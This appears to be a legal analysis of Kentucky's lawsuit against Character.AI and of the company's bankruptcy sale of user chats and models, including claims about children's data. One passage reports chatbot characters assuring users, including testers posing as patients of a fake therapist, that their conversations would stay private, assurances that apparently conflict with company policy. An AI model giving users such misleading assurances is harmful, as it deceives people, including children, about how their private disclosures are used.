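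A federal appeals court drew a similar distinction in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), a case about a company that sold background reports. The court held that Section 230 did not block claims that the company had failed to give people copies of their own files, because that duty had nothing to do with publishing. Most duties under the Data Protection Act are also unrelated to publishing.

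Count II is slightly more vulnerable because it alleges that the chatbots induced children to disclose secrets, so part of Coleman's case depends on what the characters said. If a user had written a character solely to ask children about their fears, the company might argue that this part of the claim blames it for the user's idea.

In the TikTok case, the Scott Circuit Court held that Section 230 did not require dismissal because Coleman was challenging TikTok's own design choices and statements, not any particular video. That reasoning carries over to data collection, which is also the company's own conduct. The order's result is more solid than the authorities it cites. Judge Gabhart cites *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) for the point that negligent-design claims fall outside Section 230, but the court in *Barnes* blocked the negligence claim and let the plaintiff continue only with a claim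 that Yahoo had broken a promise. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) would have been a better citation because the court there allowed a negligent-design claim.

### The First Amendment

Coleman's answer to Section 230 creates some risk under the First Amendment. If the chatbots' words are the company's own content, the company can argue that they are also its own speech and therefore protected from government restriction.

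Character Technologies made a free-speech argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case in federal court in Florida. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

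Her ruling left the question open for later in the case, but Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, as Horwitz reports, so the court never decided it and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts are still hearing the argument. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

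Even if chatbot output is speech, the state might still be able to regulate what happens to the user's messages. The company's best precedent on data is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. The Court suggested that creating and sharing information is speech. In 2023 a federal judge in California relied partly on *Sorrell* to block the state's design code for children's online services, including its limits on collecting and using children's data. An appeals court upheld only part of that order in 2024 and sent the rest back for closer analysis.

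Coleman can distinguish *Sorrell*. Vermont had restricted the records mainly when drug companies wanted them for marketing, so the law disfavoured certain speakers and messages. Kentucky's Act requires consent whatever the company wants to say. In 2021 an Illinois court upheld a comparable consent rule against Clearview AI, which had built a database of faceprints from online photographs. The court accepted that collecting the data had some First Amendment protection, but found that the state's interest in privacy justified the rule.

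Parental consent is a harder case for a chatbot than for most websites. A child can read a news site that collects no personal data about her, but a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it. Requiring a parent to approve the processing therefore means, in practice, requiring a parent to approve the conversation. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let California require a parent's involvement before minors could buy violent video games. Character.AI could cite that decision, though COPPA has required parental consent to data collection since 2000 and no court has struck it down.

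The strength of the defence would depend on which order Coleman sought. An order not to train on a known child's old chats without a parent's permission would restrict almost nothing that anyone says. An order to turn away users under 13 until a parent consents would raise the problem in *Brown*, but would closely follow COPPA. An order forbidding characters to ask children about their feelings would regulate the conversation itself, so a judge should be much more sceptical of it.

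The TikTok order only partly supports Coleman. Judge Gabhart held that Coleman was challenging the design and marketing of a commercial product, but left open whether the evidence would later show an intrusion on TikTok's editorial choices. The Scott Circuit Court also relied on the rule that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. That rule helps with Coleman's allegation that Character.AI concealed its training (Count I), but not with Count III, because the violation alleged there would be the same even if the company had told the truth.

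### Can a Kentucky court judge the founders?

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over each defendant. If a defendant is outside Kentucky, the judge asks whether the state's long-arm statute covers their conduct, and then whether they have enough connection with Kentucky to make the suit fair under the US Constitution. The claim must also arise from or relate to that connection.

The company's jurisdiction defence has little chance of succeeding. In the TikTok case, the Scott Circuit Court found jurisdiction because the company had allegedly contracted with hundreds of thousands of Kentuckians, aimed advertising at particular counties and collected location data from users in the state. Character Technologies has fewer Kentucky users, and Coleman alleges no local advertising. But it sold subscriptions to Kentuckians, stored their conversations and once registered to do business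 in the state, which is far more than the single sale that Kentucky's Supreme Court found insufficient in *Hinners v. Robey* (2011).

Shazeer and De Freitas are different, because a company's contacts do not automatically count as its officers' contacts. All the TikTok defendants were companies, so Judge Gabhart had no reason to consider this problem.

The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas designed and coded the model, raised money for a national launch and knew that Kentuckians would use the product. He calls this conduct "expressly aimed at a nationwide market that includes Kentucky". On that theory, the founder of nearly any successful app could be sued personally in all 50 states. The Attorney General does not allege that either man travelled to Kentucky, dealt with a Kentucky user or made a decision specifically about Kentucky. The section on De Freitas also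 looks hurried, because paragraph 43 attributes the injuries to "Shazeer's personal decisions" and then concludes that the court has power over "him".

Alternatively, Coleman alleges in paragraphs 26 and 27 that the defendants are one another's alter egos and a single enterprise. If the founders and the company were legally the same, its contacts with Kentucky would count as theirs. Kentucky courts require evidence for this, such as proof that the owners ignored the company's separate existence and used it to cause an injustice. The public complaint includes no such evidence.

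The case for jurisdiction over the founders is weakest on Count III, the Data Protection Act claim. Both had returned to Google before the Act took effect, so a claim under it about the company's data practices hardly arises from their work for Character.AI. The older consumer-protection claims fit the founders better because those claims cover the launch, which the founders led.

The same dates make it hard to treat either founder as a controller under the Act. An individual can be a controller, for example as a sole trader, but when a chief executive decides how a company uses data, the natural reading is that the company has decided. Regulators in Europe, where the term "controller" comes from, normally treat the organisation as the controller rather than the executive or employee who acts for it.

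Coleman alleges that each founder "formulated, directed, controlled, had the authority to control, or participated in" the practices at issue. The FTC uses nearly the same words when it tries to hold executives personally liable for deceptive practices. This wording may help him under the Consumer Protection Act, but a person can take part in a practice without determining the purpose of any data processing. Paragraph 39 of the complaint comes closest to alleging that a founder did so, stating that Shazeer had direct authority over data collection. The complaint makes no equivalent allegation about De Freitas.

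Under Kentucky's civil rules, a defendant who leaves lack of personal jurisdiction out of the first motion or answer generally loses the defence, so the founders would need to raise it then. If Judge Shepherd dismissed them on that ground, he would not be deciding whether they were liable, and Coleman could sue them again in California, where both men live. He might have good reason to, since they are the only defendants who have not filed for bankruptcy.

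## What does the bankruptcy mean for the lawsuit and for the stored chats?

Coleman can probably keep suing Character Technologies during its bankruptcy, but he can't collect money from it outside the bankruptcy court. The stored chats are the more urgent problem because the company plans to hand its platform and most users' chat histories to a new owner around 31 December 2026, and the Kentucky case is unlikely to be over by then.

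### From the bankruptcy filing to the auction

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, before Judge Brendan Shannon (No. 26-11603-BLS). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The company cited high costs and potential litigation, according to Bot Mutiny. It told users in the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wants to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets.

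On 13 October the company named Disney as the opening (or "stalking horse") bidder for a $20 million licence to some of its intellectual property. The licence didn't include the app, so the company needed another buyer for the app, the brand and the user base.

On 14 October, 39 states, including Kentucky, and the District of Columbia filed their notice about the sale, with Coleman's complaint as the first exhibit. The copy carries a clerk's stamp of 7 October, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). Coleman filed the unredacted text that day, so the states presumably attached that version. They set nine conditions for any buyer, including the limit on training, effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and advertising opt-outs that cover a whole account instead of one device.

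The standard contract that the company published for bidders on 5 November includes none of the attorneys general's nine conditions on user data, as Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the judge's order approving a sale.

On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed in Delaware the day before. The bidder offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Judge Shannon accepted the opening bid only on condition that the company named the backer. It is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

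By then 41 states, again including Kentucky, and the District of Columbia had objected to the terms. Their objection is dated 20 November on the docket, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). The states complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data, according to *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). They asked the judge to reject the bidder and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

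Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings will get the platform if the Smirks and Pangs deal falls through. Judge Shannon must still approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

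### Can Kentucky keep suing the company?

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, which keeps creditors from racing to seize its remaining assets. But under 11 U.S.C. 362(b)(4), a government can start or continue a case despite this automatic stay to enforce its "police and regulatory power", which includes enforcing consumer-protection law. It can also enforce any judgment it wins except a money judgment.

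Courts mostly ask whether the government is protecting the public or pursuing money for itself or for particular people. Coleman should pass that test easily on Count III, where he seeks no money. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania enforce an order requiring a bankrupt coal company to restore its mined land, even though obeying would cost money. An order to delete children's chats looks much the same in principle and would cost less to obey.

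Coleman can probably also get a ruling on penalties under the Consumer Protection Act. When Congress wrote the Bankruptcy Code in the 1970s, a House committee explained that the exception covers governments "attempting to fix damages for violation of such a law". If Judge Shepherd found 5,000 wilful violations and set the penalty at $2,000 each, he could enter a judgment for $10 million. Coleman could not seize the company's bank account to collect it. He would have to file a claim in Delaware and wait with the other creditors.

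Count V is less certain to fall within the exception, because it relies on ordinary common law to make the company surrender subscription fees and other gains. In *Chao v. Hospital Staffing Services* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky held that the exception did not protect a Labor Department suit that mainly served to get particular workers paid. If Coleman meant to return the fees to subscribers, the company could argue that the exception does not protect his claim for them either.

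By early December, as far as public reports show, nobody had asked either judge to rule on the exception. Judge Shepherd can decide whether the stay applies to his case. But if he wrongly let a claim go ahead, the company might later get his orders set aside, so Coleman would be wise to ask Judge Shannon first.

Character.AI must also keep obeying state law during the stay, because federal law (28 U.S.C. 959(b)) requires this of any bankrupt company that is still operating. The Data Protection Act has therefore applied to it throughout the sale. Coleman could presumably still send the 30-day notice, which he didn't mention in the January complaint, but if the sale closes on time, the company will hand over the platform before the 30 days end.

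### Would anyone pay the penalties?

The Bankruptcy Code doesn't give consumer-protection penalties priority over ordinary debts. At best, Coleman's claim would normally rank with those of suppliers and other unsecured creditors, behind secured lenders and the cost of the bankruptcy. In a Chapter 7 liquidation it would rank lower, because section 726 puts penalties that don't compensate anyone for a loss behind other unsecured claims.

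That order of payment doesn't automatically apply in Chapter 11, but it affects the bargaining. A Chapter 11 plan must give each creditor who votes against it at least as much as a Chapter 7 liquidation would, so the suppliers could insist on getting that amount before Kentucky got anything.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $30 million is left for unsecured creditors. Kentucky is owed a $10 million penalty, and the other creditors are owed $90 million. If everyone ranks equally, each gets 30 cents on the dollar, so Kentucky gets $3 million. If the penalty ranks last, the other creditors take the full $30 million and Kentucky gets nothing.

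The real amount is uncertain, but the two winning bids bring in only about $44.7 million in cash before costs. That is less than the $56 million maximum penalty for one wilful violation per Kentucky account with a declared age under 18. Coleman might argue that penalties for violations after 12 October are a cost of running the bankrupt business, which would put them ahead of some other claims for payment, but courts have disagreed about such arguments.

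Governments have at least 180 days from the bankruptcy filing to submit a claim, which gives Kentucky until about 10 April 2027. A claim would protect the state's place among the creditors while Judge Shepherd decided the amount.

### The founders are not in bankruptcy

The stay ordinarily protects only the company, so Coleman can continue the case against Shazeer and De Freitas. They might ask Judge Shannon to extend the stay to them, which bankruptcy judges do in unusual circumstances, such as when the company has agreed to cover whatever its officers have to pay. A judgment against the officers would then be, in effect, a judgment against the company.

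Coleman's allegation that the founders and the company are alter egos somewhat helps the founders, who could reply that a suit against them is therefore a suit against the bankrupt company. He would be safer relying on what each man did personally.

The founders probably can't use the bankruptcy to escape Kentucky's claims permanently. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a Chapter 11 plan could not release claims against the company's owners, who were not bankrupt themselves, without the claimants' consent.

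### When can a bankrupt company sell private data?

Congress dealt with this question in 2005, after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, had tried to sell customer information that it had promised never to share. The information included children's names and birthdates. (A Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart eventually paid $50,000 to have it destroyed.)

The rule is in 11 U.S.C. 363(b)(1). It applies if the company told people it would not transfer their personal information to outsiders and that policy was in force when it filed for bankruptcy. The company then has two ways to sell the information:

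1. It can show that the sale is consistent with the policy.
2. It can ask the judge to approve the sale after a hearing. The judge must first order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court. The judge must then weigh the circumstances and find that nobody has shown that the sale would break another law.

Character Technologies argues that its policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, called the policy "ambiguous" in an objection on 27 October. The states point to a sentence telling users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company could answer that selling a whole business is different from selling information, and many state privacy laws make the same distinction,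 but a user who isn't a lawyer probably wouldn't.

The chatbots' assurances about privacy have been firmer than those in the policy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the US Trustee's filing, in which a chatbot was asked whether conversations might be shared and replied, "Not without your explicit permission". According to Jones, a character posing as a therapist told testers that their secrets would stay "just between you and me". I doubt a judge would treat a language model's improvised answer as the company's policy under section 363, but Coleman could use such answers as the specific statements that his concealment claim in Count I lacks.

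Under the rule, only the policy in force on 12 October 2026 counts, even for people who signed up in 2022. The US Trustee therefore also asked the company to put earlier versions on record and explain how it had told users about changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). That record could also help Coleman, since his claim about "retroactively" repurposed data depends on what the old policies promised.

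At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. He later ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, as Nguyen reported in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). Under section 332, Thomson can advise the judge on the privacy policy, on what users would lose or gain from the sale, and on less harmful alternatives. The judge doesn't have to follow her advice. Thomson is supposed to report before any assets change hands, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). None of her findings had become public by 5 December, two days before the hearing.

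### Which chats would the buyer get?

The company denies that the deal is a sale of data. The Character.AI Team wrote that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company also promised that "no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data" will go to the buyer. This is a concession to the states, which had asked for children's chats to be left out.

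How much the exclusion protects minors depends on how the company decides who is under 18, which the announcement doesn't explain. Maya, the 12-year-old who gave her real birthdate, should be easy to exclude. Ruth, who claimed to be 21, would be excluded only if the company's age checks had identified her as a minor.

When deciding which accounts to hold back from the sale, the company should let its age-estimation software lean toward flagging users as children. An estimate too weak to prove that the company knew a child's age may still be good enough for this, because a wrongly flagged adult would only have the annoyance of proving her age to get her old chats back, whereas a missed child would have her private chats sold to an investment firm's new company.

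The company's reason for the transfer also doesn't fit every adult account. Its records showed 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, but it now has about 12 million active monthly users worldwide, according to Smalley. Even if every active user were American and had one account, over 9 million US accounts would be inactive, unless the company has already deleted them. Their owners don't need uninterrupted access to chats they abandoned years ago. The company could exclude those chats from the transfer, or include them only if the owner logs in and agrees.

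Active users have probably left a very large record. The US Trustee says in a filing that they typically spend two hours a day on the service, far more than the press figures in Coleman's complaint suggest. That average may count only the days when people log in. The Illinois Attorney General says each chat is linked to the user's profile, IP address and other metadata.

Disney has said it will hire most of the company's workforce, according to Dupré, so after the sale a company with few staff and no product could still hold the chats from over two million minors' accounts. Deleting the chats would protect the children, but Coleman may need some of them as evidence of what the company collected and which users' ages it knew. The Data Protection Act lets a company keep data to defend legal claims. A sensible court order would place the records with an independent custodian, allow access only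 for the lawsuits, and set a date for destroying them.

### What about models trained on children's chats?

Smirks and Pangs is also buying Character.AI's models. The promise about under-18 users covers their accounts and "associated data", and the company could easily argue that a model's weights are neither. Leaving a child's chats out of the sale does not change a model that the company has already trained on them.

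According to Jones, the company acknowledges in a public document about its training data that it trains models on users' interactions and that the data it processes and filters may contain personal information. This supports Coleman's basic allegation that the company trained on chats, but not the allegation that it hid doing so. Jones notes that nobody has established whether the company trained on the chats of Megan Garcia's son.

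In their November objection, the states asked Judge Shannon to exclude from the sale any models trained on certain kinds of sensitive data. They cited FTC settlements, including the Kurbo one and one with Everalbum, a photo app that had to destroy facial recognition models built from users' pictures. The companies agreed to those orders after the FTC accused them of breaking the law. Judge Shannon has a weaker basis for ordering destruction at a sale hearing, when no court has yet found that Character.AI trained on anyone's chats unlawfully.

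The judge could reasonably ask which models were trained on minors' chats, and the company may be able to answer. According to the states, it told its proposed buyer that it keeps records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are good, the judge could let the sale proceed with the models that weren't trained on minors' chats and hold back the rest. If nearly all the models were trained on them, the buyer might have to run the characters on someone else's model and would surely want to pay less. I think the states are right that the judge should see these records before he approves the sale, because he can't choose sensibly without them.

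### Does the Data Protection Act apply to the sale?

Kentuckians can't use their right to opt out of data sales to stop the transfer of their chats to Smirks and Pangs. The Act's definition of a sale excludes a transfer made as part of a merger, acquisition, bankruptcy or similar transaction in which the recipient takes control of all or part of the company's assets. Smirks and Pangs is taking over the whole platform, so the exclusion clearly applies. A data broker that bought only the chat logs might argue that the exclusion applies to it too, since the logs are an asset. That reading would make the exclusion much wider than lawmakers probably intended.

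The exclusion applies only to the word "sale". Transferring data still counts as processing, so the company needs verifiable parental consent before it transfers a known child's chats. The promise to leave minors out therefore does no more than the law already requires for an account like Maya's, but it goes well beyond Kentucky law for a 15-year-old's.

Once the sale closes, the buyer will decide how to use the chats, which will make it the controller. It will probably meet the Act's threshold of 100,000 consumers, because excluding declared minors lowers the rough estimate of Kentucky accounts only from 290,000 to about 262,000. The number could be much lower if the buyer doesn't take over old accounts. If it meets the threshold, the buyer would owe Kentuckians the same duties that Character Technologies owes them now.

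Kentuckians' right to deletion comes from the Act, and a contract between two companies can't remove it, even though the states are right that the sale terms they saw did not require the buyer to honour deletion requests. Users in states with no general privacy law have no such protection, so the sale terms matter more to them.

Two parts of the Act may become easier to enforce. A new owner's plans for the chats would probably count as new, so the duty to assess risks in writing should apply to them. The new-purpose rule could also limit training, depending on which privacy policy the judge applies. But Coleman would have to send the buyer a separate notice and allow it 30 days to fix any violations before seeking a penalty.

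### Could an injunction follow the platform to its new owner?

After the sale, Character Technologies would no longer run the service, so an order to stop collecting children's chats would have no effect on it. The company would still hold the minors' data it had withheld from the sale, and Count III would become mostly a claim about storing and deleting that data.

Injunctions often name a company's "successors", but in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the US Supreme Court explained that the word doesn't bind every later owner. Whether an owner is bound depends on its relationship with the original defendant. A buyer that knowingly continues the same wrong is easier to bind than one that merely bought the equipment. Coleman also doesn't yet have an injunction that could bind the buyer.

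Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In the *Trans World Airlines* case (2003), the appeals court that covers Delaware held that American Airlines had bought TWA's assets free of job discrimination claims, including those brought by a federal agency. Judge Shannon could similarly protect Smirks and Pangs from penalties for what Character.AI did before the sale.

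He can't give the buyer permission to break Kentucky law afterwards. In *Elliott v. General Motors* (2016), a federal appeals court in New York held that the order protecting the company that bought GM's business did not cover claims based on the buyer's own conduct. If Smirks and Pangs trains a model on a known child's old chats in February 2027, Coleman can pursue the company for that training. He could ask Judge Shepherd to add the claim to the existing case, but a new suit after proper notice would avoid most arguments about what the buyer inherited.

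It would be easier to settle the matter in the sale order. A group of states sought this in 2025, when they asked a Texas bankruptcy judge to ensure that consumer claims survived the sale of a home solar lender's assets (Cameron, 2025, *States Want Consumer Claims Saved In Solar Mosaic Sale*). Federal law already preserves borrowers' claims when a bankrupt lender's consumer loans are sold, but it has no equivalent rule for people whose private conversations are sold.

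The 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, the genetic testing company, shows how much states can get by bargaining over the order. States objected to the sale of customers' genetic data, and the company sold its business for $305 million to TTAM, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia then dropped their opposition, partly because TTAM was arguably an affiliate and no data would physically move, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025). Delaware accepted the sale in return for stronger privacy terms in the order, although it still thought the sale might violate its laws, according to Privacy Daily's *More States Signal Their Approval of 23andMe Sale* (2025). Character.AI's users start from a weaker position, because their buyer is a company formed in November with no record of handling data. But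 the states have an advantage they lacked with 23andMe, because the company has already said publicly that it will leave minors' data out. They can ask Judge Shannon to make that promise binding and to define who counts as a minor.
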